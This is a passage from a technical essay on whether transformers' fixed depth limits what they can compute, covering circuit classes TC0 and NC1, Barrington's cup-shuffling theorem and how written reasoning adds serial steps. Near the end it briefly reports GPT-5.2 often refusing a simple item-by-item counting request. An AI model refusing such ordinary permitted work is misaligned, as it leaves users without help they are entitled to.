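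The history of the transformer is good evidence that a shallower design that could absorb more data was the better choice for the hardware available, but it is weaker evidence that depth is unimportant. A strictly step-by-step network on the scale of today's leading transformers would take so long to train that hardly anyone has made the comparison. Transformers also kept a loop where it slows training little, since each token they generate becomes input for the next.

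### A hundred steps in the brain

Feldman and Ballard made an influential biological argument for width in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982). A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, yet people can recognize a face or a word in a few hundred milliseconds. That leaves time for fewer than a hundred neurons to fire one after another. The AI programs of the day needed millions of steps, so the brain had to be relying on billions of neurons working at once. A hundred steps is also close to the number of layers in a large transformer such as GPT-3, which has 96.

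The hundred-step argument is sound for what people can do at a glance, but long division and planning a building take longer. At five milliseconds a step, an hour of thought allows 720,000 steps in sequence. Even if only three steps a second advance the reasoning, the chain is more than 10,000 steps long. Many loops in the brain feed later activity back into earlier areas, and people extend these loops by talking to themselves and writing things down. The argument therefore supports wide, shallow networks for perception and quick judgement, but leaves open how much depth deliberate thought needs.

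Quick recognition also depends on years of learning. A chess master may see a good move at once because of thousands of hours of practice, so a short chain of steps can depend on a very long one that came before it.

### Trained weights as advice

Complexity theory describes this kind of preparation as nonuniformity. A circuit accepts inputs of one fixed length, so solving a problem in general takes a family of circuits, one for each length. In a uniform family, a simple program can build every circuit, while in a nonuniform family each circuit may have its own information built in, called advice, no matter how long it took to find. In *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that he used to think of nonuniformity mainly as a technicality, but that AI has changed this. Training is a long search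 done in advance, and the finished weights are the advice.

Finding the shortest route between two towns shows how advice can replace depth. The usual method works outwards from the start, one stage at a time. But if the map never changes, the distance between every pair of towns can be computed in advance and stored in a table, so that each question takes a single lookup. For 10,000 towns, the table has about 50 million entries. Much of what people ask of AI resembles questions about a fixed map, because the grammar of English and the laws of chemistry don't change from one question to the next.

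Fortnow adds that little has been proved about the limits of such circuits. Theorists can't rule out that TC0 circuits with advice solve every problem in NEXP, a class far larger than P. So the theorems on what shallow networks cannot do rest on unproved assumptions. But Fortnow would find it "incredibly surprising" if these circuits could solve even all of P, so advice is not a reason to expect the assumptions to be false.

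Liu and Preechakul's group concedes that a network may only need to do well on typical inputs. For practical purposes, this is the stronger reply to the hardness theorems, but it is hard to test because nobody has a good description of the inputs a general-purpose AI will receive.

Advice has to fit inside the network. A trillion 16-bit weights take up two terabytes, while a table of answers to every question about 100 yes-or-no facts would need about 10³⁰ entries. So the weights can only help where the answers follow patterns, and they cannot contain the distances on a map the network has never seen. Finding the advice also takes many sequential optimizer steps, so some of the serial work moves to training, as in the workaround for the circuit game.

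### Shallow methods for problems that look sequential

Adding, sorting and finding the best running total all looked more sequential than they were. For one large family of computations, a theorem guarantees that a shallow method exists. An arithmetic circuit uses only addition and multiplication, so its output is a polynomial in its inputs. The degree of the polynomial is the largest number of inputs, counting repeats, that any one term multiplies together. Valiant, Skyum, Berkowitz and Rackoff (1983), in *Fast Parallel Computation of Polynomials Using Few Processors*, proved that a circuit with s gates and degree d has an equivalent whose depth is at most a constant times

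log d × (log s + log d)

If the number of gates s and the degree d grow no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, the depth grows no faster than (log n)². A circuit with a million gates and degree 1,000 might have a chain of hundreds of thousands of steps, which the theorem reduces to a constant times a few hundred.

The proof works by repeatedly halving the degree. Suppose the output has degree 2m. Some multiplication gates leading to it have a result of degree above m but two inputs of degree at most m. The output is a sum with one term for each of these gates. Each term is the product of the gate's two inputs and a polynomial that describes how the gate's result feeds into the output. All three factors have degree at most m, so the same step works on each of them. After about log d rounds, nothing is left to split. Each round adds at most s terms, which an addition tree does in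 log s levels.

One example is the determinant of a matrix, a number that shows whether a system of linear equations has a unique solution. The schoolbook method clears one column at a time, which takes 1,000 rounds for a matrix with 1,000 columns. But the determinant is a polynomial of degree 1,000, so a circuit can compute it in depth proportional to (log n)², which is about 100 for n = 1,000. Any arithmetic circuit of manageable size and degree can be parallelized in this way, whereas most theorists expect that some problems in P are not in NC.

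The theorem's shallow circuit has to track how pairs of gates affect each other, and a million gates form a trillion pairs, so reducing depth can require an enormous amount of extra work. The possible reduction also depends on the polynomial's degree. One level of multiplication can at most double the degree, so any arithmetic circuit provably needs at least 1,000 levels to square a number 1,000 times in a row, which gives degree 2^1000. The theorem does not cover the comparisons and branches that most programs use. It does not cover deep neural networks either, because the degree multiplies from layer to layer.

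In *Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto* (1996), Rivest, Shamir and Wagner use repeated squaring to hide a message. To read it, the solver must square a number, say, a trillion times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number at each step. They believe that no one can skip ahead without knowing the prime factors of the divisor. Someone who knows them needs only a few thousand multiplications. Whether this computation is deep therefore depends on what the solver already knows, much as with the fixed map.

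Trained networks find shortcuts of their own that can mislead researchers. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) describes models that were trained on chains of up to 40 relations, such as the employer of the sister of a friend, and seemed to handle chains of 80. When the researchers swapped parts of the model's internal state between examples, the answer depended almost entirely on the last few relations. This was probably because many starting points led to the same place, so the early links soon stopped mattering. Chains of 80 relations in the original data had therefore needed only a few steps, and the researchers rebuilt the data so that different starting points stayed separate. A high score on long chains is poor evidence of serial reasoning unless someone has ruled out such shortcuts.

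## What a network of fixed depth cannot compute

Training misses some shortcuts, so a trained model's failure on a problem does not prove that the problem has no shallow solution. Circuit complexity instead concerns what any circuit of a given size and depth could compute, however its gates were chosen. The relevant measure is how depth grows with input length. *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (Lyu, Liu and Yan, 2026) points out that an image network with 152 layers still has constant depth in this sense, because it applies the same 152 layers to every input.

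### AC0, TC0, NC1 and L

The circuits in this table all have polynomial size, meaning the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n.

| Class | What it allows | A problem it contains |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Fixed depth, with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that read any number of wires | Adding two numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus gates that take a majority vote | Adding up n numbers |
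| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n, with gates that read at most two wires | Evaluating a logical formula |
| L | An ordinary program whose working memory is proportional to log n bits | Deciding whether a network of two-way roads connects two towns |

The classes form a chain, in which ⊊ means "contained in and smaller than" and ⊆ means "contained in and possibly equal to":

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NC ⊆ P

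A program can evaluate an NC1 circuit with very little memory because it only has to store its current place in the circuit, as a list of about log n left and right turns from the output gate. Such a program has only polynomially many possible states, so a parallel machine can trace its whole run by computing where two steps lead from each state, then four, then eight, which puts L inside NC.

Theorists have proved only the first gap in the chain, between AC0 and TC0. In the early 1980s Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and independently Ajtai, proved that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. TC0 circuits can compute it by counting the 1s. Most researchers expect the other classes to differ as well, but nobody has proved even that TC0 is smaller than P.

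### Why a transformer fits inside TC0

In their paper on the parallelism tradeoff, Merrill and Sabharwal convert a transformer with a fixed number of layers into a TC0 circuit. They assume logarithmic precision, meaning that each number inside the model has at most c × log n bits, where n is the number of tokens and c is a constant. For a million tokens, that is about 20c bits.

1. Comparing one token with another involves a fixed number of these numbers, so it depends on some k × log n bits in total. That many bits can take only n^k different values. The circuit can therefore hold a table with the answer to every case, which takes two or three levels of AND and OR gates.
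2. The circuit makes all n² comparisons at the same time, which costs more gates but no more depth.
3. Attention then adds up contributions from all n tokens, and here the circuit needs majority gates. With some constant inputs to shift the threshold, a majority gate can test whether a total reaches a given value. A bit in the fours place goes into the gate four times, a bit in the eights place eight times, and so on. The number of copies stays polynomial because no number has more than c × log n bits. One gate tests each possible total, and the true total is the highest value that passes.
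4. Dividing by the sum of the attention weights, and everything else the layer does to a single token, again depends on only a few numbers, so more tables suffice.
5. Each layer thus becomes a circuit of fixed depth, and stacking a fixed number of them gives another circuit of fixed depth.

Logarithmic precision simplifies the proof, but the result does not depend on it. According to Lyu and colleagues, later work by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Chiang covers numbers whose length grows as any fixed power of n. That includes the 16-bit and 32-bit formats that real models use.

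Those formats have constant precision, which lowers the limit. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, a running total that increases by 1 at each step gets stuck at 256, because 257 rounds back down to 256. A model that cannot count beyond some fixed number lacks the counting ability that distinguishes TC0 from AC0. Li, Liu and colleagues proved in 2024 that transformers that round every sum to a fixed number of bits can solve only problems in AC0. Parity is outside AC0, so no such model can compute it on inputs of every length. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption. In practice, chips usually compute long sums in 32 bits, where counting by ones works up to about 16.8 million. For texts shorter than that, TC0 describes the models better.

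State-space models such as Mamba are recurrent networks, so one might expect them to escape the limit. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that the common designs do not. The update has the form

new state = A × old state + contribution of the current token

Each token's contribution to the final state is therefore multiplied by all the As that come after it. In some designs A is the same matrix at every step. In Mamba it changes with the input, but it only rescales each entry of the state separately, so the long products are products of ordinary numbers. TC0 circuits can multiply n numbers together, so they can compute every state without first computing the earlier ones. The proof fails if A is a general matrix that depends on the input, or if the update is nonlinear. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal show that such models can solve the problem described next.

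### Five cups and 1,024 shuffles

Suppose five cups stand in a row and somebody rearranges them 1,024 times, each time in one of the 120 possible ways. One can find the overall rearrangement by combining the first two moves, then combining the result with the third, and so on, which takes 1,023 sequential steps. But combining rearrangements is associative, like addition, so one can instead combine neighbouring moves in 512 pairs, then combine the 512 results in 256 pairs, and finish after 10 rounds. This also takes 1,023 combinations, each a lookup in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. The problem is therefore in NC1.

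Larger tables reduce the number of rounds. Combining four moves at a time takes 5 rounds and a table of about 207 million entries, while combining 32 at a time takes 2 rounds and about 10⁶⁶ entries. Some circuits are smaller than these tables, but nobody knows of one that keeps the number of rounds fixed while its size grows only polynomially with the length of the sequence.

Probably no TC0 circuit can track five cups, because Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is NC1-complete. Any circuit of logarithmic depth can be rewritten as a sequence of cup moves. Leaving the cups alone stands for "false", and moving all five in a cycle stands for "true". For one input the cycle is 1→2→3→4→5→1, and for the other it is 1→3→5→4→2→1. The sequence for AND applies the first input's move, then the second's, then undoes the first, then undoes the second. If either input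 is false, the remaining moves cancel and the cups end where they began. If both are true, the result is the cycle 1→3→2→5→4→1, which also stands for "true". NOT needs only a small change to one of the moves. Each level of gates makes the sequence at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth log n becomes a sequence of about n² moves. A TC0 circuit that could track five cups could therefore evaluate every circuit in NC1, and the two classes would be equal.

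With fewer cups the problem is easier. For two cups, only the parity of the number of swaps matters. For three or four, the order of the moves matters, but one can break the problem into a few layers where order does not matter, and TC0 circuits can handle each layer. Five is the smallest number of cups for which no such breakdown exists.

The cup problem can be solved in few parallel rounds, so it is not inherently serial, although a fixed-depth transformer probably can't solve it at every length. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 moves, and 20 are enough for a million. Most of the problems that researchers use to show the limits of transformers, including formula evaluation and graph connectivity, are also not inherently serial. They lie outside TC0 if the usual conjectures hold, but well inside NC. The results therefore support the claim that a fixed number of layers is too few. They give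 much less support to the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, which is about problems that seem to need a chain of steps as long as some power of the input length.

Lyu and colleagues apply Barrington's theorem to vision. The rotations of an icosahedron combine in the same way as 60 of the 120 cup moves, so they argue that no image model of fixed depth can represent three-dimensional rotation faithfully. In their tests, image models' representations did get worse as more rotations were combined. But the theoretical argument has a gap, because the network receives only the final picture, in which the rotations have already taken effect, and so does not have to multiply them together. An icosahedron has only 60 such rotations, and a network could in principle store the right representation for each of the 60 views.

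### What a little depth buys

Letting depth grow slowly with input length solves much of the problem with fixed depth. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers can recognize every regular language if they repeat a block of layers about log n times on an input of length n. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize by reading from left to right, such as all strings with an even number of 1s. Each symbol defines a map from the machine's current state to its next state. Composing these maps is associative, so the cup players' tree works here too. The construction uses a repeated block of eight layers and nine final layers, with the same weights for every input length.

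Graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path joins two points, also takes about log n rounds. In the first round, the usual method finds all pairs of points within two links of each other. In the second, it finds all pairs within four links by checking whether some midpoint is within two links of both points. Each later round doubles the distance in the same way.

Merrill and Sabharwal also calculate that, in networks of ordinary size, 32 layers are enough for strings of up to 107 symbols and graphs of up to 128 points, while 80 layers are enough for 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points. The string figures imply about four extra layers for each doubling of the length, half as many as in the construction described above, so the exponential growth of length with depth is more reliable than the exact lengths. For graphs, the amount of work becomes the limit long before the depth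 does. With 2.1 billion points, the method would have to check about 10²⁸ combinations of start, midpoint and end in every round.

Adding width is a poor substitute for adding depth. Under the usual conjectures, a fixed-depth model would need a width that grows faster than any power of the input length to recognize some regular languages. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained models on hard regular languages, the depth needed to learn them grew roughly as the logarithm of the input length, so in this case training found the logarithmic-depth solutions that theory shows are possible.

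*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) supports the same rate of growth with a different argument. It compares a transformer to many machines with limited memory that exchange messages in rounds. Researchers who study such machines conjecture that connectivity needs about log n rounds. If they are right, logarithmic depth is necessary as well as sufficient.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in a separate paper in 2025 exactly how far repeated layers can go. They add padding, which consists of blank tokens that carry no information but give the model room for intermediate results. Padding adds width, since the model processes all the blanks together. With a polynomial number of blanks, the classes match exactly:

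| How often the block repeats | Repetitions for a million tokens, up to a constant | What the padded model can solve |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of times | The same as for ten tokens | TC0 |
| log n | 20 | TC1 |
| (log n)² | 400 | TC2 |
| (log n)^d | 20^d | TC^d |

Here TC^d is the class of problems that majority circuits of polynomial size can solve in depth proportional to (log n)^d. Together these classes make up NC. The first row shows that the TC0 limit is tight, because a padded transformer of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in TC0. The table as a whole shows that a transformer with enough layers and blanks can solve any problem that parallelizes well. The transformers in the table cannot solve P-complete problems if P is larger than NC.

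### Limits that need no conjecture

A few limits hold however the open questions about complexity classes are resolved. Some of these apply to hard-attention transformers, in which each attention head selects the highest-scoring positions instead of averaging over all positions. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites proofs that confine some of these models to low-level circuit classes. The most restricted ones fall within AC0, so they cannot compute parity for inputs of every length.

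In 2024, Chen, Peng and Wu proved an unconditional limit on transformers with ordinary attention. The task is to compose functions given as tables in the prompt, much like answering "Who is the doctor of the manager of Anna?" from a list of managers and a list of doctors. A language model with a fixed number of layers, L, can compose L such functions over n tokens only if its width grows as some power of n. A model with one more layer needs exponentially less width.

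The proof avoids the open questions about circuits by counting information. A language model reads from left to right, so a token cannot use anything that comes after it, and each token can pass on only as many bits as its list of numbers can hold. If the prompt presents the functions in an unhelpful order, the numbers at an early token cannot depend on which entries will matter later, and they hold too few bits to pass on every entry. The theorem therefore does not apply to a model whose width grows quickly enough with the input. The power of n may also be very small, so the theorem does not give a length at which a real model with thousands of numbers per token must fail.

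Proving much stronger limits without assumptions would require solving old problems about circuits. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) proves this for ReLU networks, a standard kind of neural network. A few ReLU units can imitate a threshold gate, which takes a weighted majority vote. So any proof that some explicit yes-or-no problem cannot be solved by polynomial-size ReLU networks of any fixed depth would also prove that the problem lies outside TC0. Nobody has proved a strong lower bound even for depth-three threshold circuits.

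Even at depth two, the limits of networks are only partly known. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) considers the problem of deciding whether the number of positions where two bit strings both have a 1 is odd. Two-layer sigmoid networks of polynomial size cannot compute this if their weights are also polynomial and their outputs clearly separate yes from no. If the weights can be arbitrarily large, nobody has shown that any explicit function requires a two-layer network of more than polynomial size.

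### Trading size for depth

General logic circuits have nothing as strong as the theorem of Valiant and colleagues on arithmetic circuits, because such a theorem would imply that P equals NC. For decades the best general result has been one that Paterson and Valiant proved in 1976, that any circuit with s gates has an equivalent whose depth is at most a constant times

s / log s

For a billion gates the logarithm is about 30, so the theorem reduces a chain of a billion steps to about 33 million, times the theorem's constant. The shallower circuit may also be exponentially larger. This is the only reduction in depth guaranteed for serial computation in general, though particular problems often compress much better.

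Shallow circuits can be made much shallower, but only by making them much larger. *Circuit Depth Reductions* (2018) states Valiant's 1977 result that any circuit with size proportional to n and depth proportional to log n has an equivalent with just three levels. The last gate of that equivalent combines about 2^(δn / log log n) parts, where δ is a constant. Because log log n grows so slowly, this number is almost exponential in n. Removing even a logarithmic amount of depth may therefore require an impractically large circuit.

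### Where the conjectures stand in late 2026

Most of these limits assume that TC0 is smaller than NC1 or that NC is smaller than P. Complexity theorists had more reason than usual to doubt such assumptions in 2026, because AI systems refuted several conjectures that researchers had relied on for years. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published an Anthropic model's refutations of two conjectures about running times. One said that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps, and the other said that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n towns takes about n³. The exponents fell only slightly, to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

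OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the new running time as roughly

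2^(constant × n × log log n / √(log n))

The improvement appears only for enormous inputs. For a million variables, log log n / √(log n) is about 0.97, so even if the constant is 1, the exponent is hardly smaller. Fortnow also explains that the method gives nothing new for other hard problems such as the travelling salesman problem, and that results derived from the hypothesis may still be true.

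All three refuted conjectures were about the total number of operations, so they do not directly bear on depth. But their refutations show that decades of failed attempts to find a better method do less to show that none exists than it seemed. The history of TC0 gives a similar reason for caution. Long division looks sequential, and it took until 2001 for Hesse to show that TC0 circuits simple enough for a small program to build can do it.

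The proof of VP ≠ VNP confirmed what most researchers expected, and it comes closer to the question of depth. The theorem of Valiant and colleagues shows that the circuits in VP can be made shallow. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the corresponding statement for logic circuits would therefore be that circuits of polynomial size and depth about (log n)² cannot count the solutions to NP problems. The new theorem does not imply this, because arithmetic circuits may be much weaker than logic circuits. For example, one can quickly test whether an arithmetic circuit always gives zero by trying random inputs, but deciding whether a logic circuit always gives "false" is as hard as any problem in NP.

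As of early December 2026, whether TC0 equals NC1 and whether NC equals P both appear to be open questions. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results up to October 7, includes proofs that randomness gives no extra power to programs in L and that a quantum version of AC0 cannot compute parity, but it lists no proof that either pair of classes differs. In November, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* described lower bounds for depth-two threshold circuits as a major open problem. A proof that some NC1 problem needs threshold circuits of more than polynomial size at every fixed depth would have solved it.

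Progress has also been modest for circuits of unlimited depth. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, obtains and extends a result by Weis that the number of two-input gates needed to compute certain functions grows faster than n. Proving by this route that a problem is outside P would require showing that the number of gates grows faster than every power of n.

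Experts disagree about how soon larger questions, such as whether P ≠ NP, will be settled. On November 25, after OpenAI proved that multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^(9/4) operations, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt close. He had never expected a lower bound of this kind to be much easier than P ≠ NP. A week later, Fortnow predicted in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that neither people nor machines would prove it in his lifetime. He thinks researchers still lack any good approach. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not show how much depth the problems inside P require.

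### What either answer would change

A proof that TC0 is smaller than NC1 would turn the limits on tracking cups, evaluating formulas and determining graph connectivity into theorems. It would have little immediate effect on engineering, since most people who design models already assume TC0 is smaller. It also might not establish whether a model with 100 layers fails after a thousand moves or after a trillion.

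If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, a network of fixed depth could track five cups through a sequence of any length. Allender and Koucký showed in 2010 that such a network could have a reasonable size. Suppose the circuits for n moves had n^100 gates. Dividing the moves into groups of n^0.001 would mean that each group needed only n^0.1 gates, and all the groups together about n^1.1. Repeating this for 1,000 rounds would combine all the moves. The depth would be fixed at several thousand levels, however, which might be worse in practice than 20 rounds of a tree.

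By the same argument, theorists could separate the two classes by proving that composing permutations takes more than n^1.1 gates at every fixed depth. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved a similar bound for parity in the 1990s, counting wires instead of gates, but their exponent falls towards 1 as the depth increases.

Lyu and colleagues write that equality would let a single forward pass simulate arbitrary loops of recursive reasoning. That overstates the consequence, because equality would reduce only computations of logarithmic depth to constant depth. A chain of a million dependent steps would generally stay long.

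For long chains, the important question is whether NC equals P. If it did, no problem in P would be inherently serial in theory, although the parallel methods might need too many processors to be practical. If NC is smaller, no network whose depth is fixed or grows slowly with input size can solve every problem in P on every input, so a model has to get the extra steps from outside a single forward pass.

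## What written reasoning adds

A language model can get extra serial steps by writing tokens and reading them back. Within a forward pass, results only move up through the layers. Layer 40 at a later token can use numbers computed at earlier tokens, but only those from layer 39 or below. A result that first appears in the top layer comes too late for the lower layers to use. But if the model writes the result as a token, that token enters the bottom layer at the start of the next pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that this is the only way back down in a standard transformer. Writing T tokens before the answer can therefore multiply the serial depth by about T.

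Brown-Cohen and colleagues also estimated the depth of a single pass by counting simple operations such as additions and multiplications along its longest path. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, they found at most 11,662 operations in a row at the longest text the model accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, the longest path could grow to almost 12 million operations.

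A token carries very little information, though. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most 17 bits, while the model's top layer holds thousands of numbers.

### A ball under five cups

Suppose a ball starts under the first of five cups, and somebody swaps two cups at a time. A model that reasons in writing can note the ball's position after each swap.

| Swap | Positions swapped | Token the model writes |
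|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 and 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 and 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 and 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 and 4 | 4 |

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer can track a ball through a series of swaps by writing down its position after each one. The latest token gives the ball's current position. The model counts the tokens it has written, and attention uses that count to fetch the next swap. A small table in the weights then gives the new position. With five positions and ten possible swaps, the table needs 50 entries. The model can track 8,000 swaps with the same few layers it uses for 8.

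Without written steps, the model must combine all eight swaps in a single pass. It can combine them in pairs, as in the tree for 1,024 shuffles, but it has to combine the later swaps before it has computed where the ball will be, so it must keep track of all five positions.

| Round | Swaps combined | Where positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 end up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 4, 2, 1, 3, 5 |
| 1 | 3–4 | 4, 5, 3, 1, 2 |
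| 1 | 5–6 | 5, 3, 2, 4, 1 |
| 1 | 7–8 | 1, 5, 3, 2, 4 |
| 2 | 1–4 | 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| 2 | 5–8 | 4, 3, 5, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 4, 1, 2, 5, 3 |

The ball started in position 1, so it ends in position 4, as before. This takes three rounds instead of eight steps, but a long enough sequence needs more rounds than a fixed number of layers can provide.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured when this happens in small transformers. Their task used 60 of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects, and in training they gave the models the correct running result after every move. Without written steps, networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 moves, however long the sequence was. Going from two layers to four almost quadrupled this number. If every two extra layers had done the same, eight layers would have followed more than 400 moves, so training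 did not find the most efficient tree. Models that wrote down each running result were right every time on sequences of up to 128 moves, the longest tested.

### What T steps can compute

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer that writes T tokens can imitate any circuit with T gates. The construction numbers the gates so that each comes after the gates it depends on.

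1. The position information for each token in the chain stores the type of the next gate and the numbers of its two inputs.
2. Attention fetches the values of those two inputs, which are either in the prompt or already in the chain.
3. The network computes the gate's output, and the model writes it as the next token.

The network has a fixed number of layers and stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and its width grows only as log n. But the theorem allows a different network for each input length, so the position information works as advice. With a polynomial number of tokens, such transformers can compute everything that polynomial-size circuits can.

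Here T is the number of gates in the circuit, not its depth. A circuit with a million gates and a depth of 20 takes a million tokens in this construction, even though a parallel machine could finish it in 20 rounds. In a wider network, where the width can grow as a power of n and the precision as log n, each token can carry the result of a whole TC0 computation instead of one gate.

Very short chains add almost no computational power. A model that writes 20 yes-or-no tokens can produce only about a million different chains. A shallow circuit can check them all at once, find the one in which every token is what the model would have written, and read off its answer. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that a chain of about log n tokens doesn't take their transformers beyond AC0 or TC0, depending on the precision. A sequence of passes therefore adds depth only if a shallow circuit of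 practical size can't work out what the model will write.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved similar results for a single network that handles inputs of every length. Their transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a step-by-step computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step, including what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To read the current symbol, the transformer adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's place on the tape, then looks for the token that records the last write there.

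| Tokens written | What the model can do | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| About log n | No known problem beyond a single pass | Problems in L |
| About n | Follow any machine with a fixed number of states | Memory proportional to n |
| About n² | Decide whether one-way roads lead from one town to another | Time of roughly n⁴ |
| Any fixed power of n | Every problem in P | Exactly P |

The upper limits apply to standard transformers whose numbers have about log n bits. The positive results need a modified design in which attention is divided evenly among the highest-scoring tokens, no token attends to itself, and each layer can rescale selected parts of its input. The limit in the last row holds because each pass compares the new token with all earlier ones, so a polynomial number of passes takes only a polynomial number of operations. Transformers can simulate every Turing machine if chains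 can be any length, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

Written reasoning lets a transformer solve P-complete problems by working like an ordinary sequential computer, with one forward pass per step. If P is larger than NC, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can solve these problems in a single pass.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that written steps let transformers do two more familiar tasks. A five-layer transformer can evaluate arithmetic expressions of any length by doing one operation at a time and copying out the rest, and a four-layer one can solve systems of linear equations by eliminating one variable at a time. Both tasks use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed prime, which avoids rounding. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer with a fixed number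 of layers and polynomial width can give the answers at every length without written steps. But both tasks, like the cup problem, have fast parallel methods, so neither is inherently serial.

Feng and colleagues also cover dynamic programming, a method that fills in a table of answers to smaller problems. One example is finding the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one word into another. For two words of 20 letters, the table has 441 entries, and each depends on up to three neighbours. A model can write out the entries one by one, but this takes more than ten times as many steps as on a parallel machine, which could fill a whole diagonal at a time and finish in 41 rounds.

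### How short can a chain be?

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved minimum chain lengths without relying on an unproved conjecture. In their version of hard attention, each head attends to only one token. They show that if the chain grows more slowly than the input, one can fix a small share of the input, say 1%, so that the answer no longer depends on the other 99%. The fixed bits attract the attention heads and so determine every token in the chain. This is impossible for parity, because changing any one bit changes the answer. A chain for parity must therefore grow in proportion to the input.

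The same holds for the median of a list and for the middle digit of a product. Amiri and colleagues give a method for multiplying N-digit numbers that takes about N log N tokens, compared with about N² for the schoolbook method. The minimum number of tokens to decide whether one point in a network leads to another grows slightly faster than the number of links.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) reaches different conclusions by simplifying attention differently. It assumes that only a fixed number of bits, plus a fixed number of tokens that the model looks up, can pass from the first part of the text to the rest. Parity then needs no chain, because one bit can summarize everything so far. But deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s takes a chain whose length is proportional to the string's. A single gate in a TC0 circuit can do that task, and transformers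 with ordinary attention can in principle do it by averaging. The minimum chain length therefore depends heavily on how one simplifies attention.

The length of a chain is also a poor measure of a problem's serial depth. Counting votes is a shallow problem, but Tomlinson and colleagues' model needs a long chain for it because a single pass can't move enough information. Following k pointers through a table takes only k tokens in the same model, however large the table is.

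Tomlinson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since replaced by newer models, on vote counting and two other tasks with 5 to 101 items. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly linearly with the number of items. This growth fits their theorems, but a model may write more than it needs. On two of the tasks, accuracy at 101 items was still almost perfect when reasoning was limited to 200 words.

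### Does training find these solutions?

The positive theorems show that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal stress, with good reason, that training may not find them.

For example, some idealized transformers can compute parity (whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s) in one pass, but transformers trained on long strings usually fail. Amiri and colleagues cite a proof by Hahn and Rofin that helps explain why. A network whose output changes when any one of many bits changes needs weights so finely tuned that slightly different ones don't work, and training rarely settles on such weights. If the model writes down the running parity, each step depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next bit of the string. Amiri and colleagues found that their trained models could skip some steps but still had to write down about every third result.

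He and colleagues found less tolerance for omitted results in their rearrangement task, where models that wrote down only some of the running results stayed at chance. They take this as evidence that a chain has to grow with the input, but a chain half as long as the input also grows with it. A four-layer network could follow about 30 moves in one pass, so combining two moves per token should have been easy. Training therefore probably caused the failure.

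Training on worked examples usually solves the problem. Feng and colleagues trained three-layer models on a million worked solutions for each of four tasks, and the models were almost always right, even when a solution was about 500 tokens long. Models that had to answer directly did much worse, even with up to five layers. A model trained on expressions with up to 15 operations also did well on expressions with 18.

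Worked solutions give a model more information as well as more depth. Li and colleagues separated the two effects by training some models to predict the intermediate results without being able to read them back. On the five-object problem, only the models that could read their own steps did well.

Even a model that can carry out the steps may not do so. When Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and asked it to count one item at a time, it often refused or jumped to a wrong total.

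### Filler tokens and looped layers

Meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, give a model more room to compute but carry no result from the top layer back to the bottom. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that this kind of padding adds width but leaves a transformer of fixed depth within TC0, as long as the number of padding tokens is polynomial in the input length.

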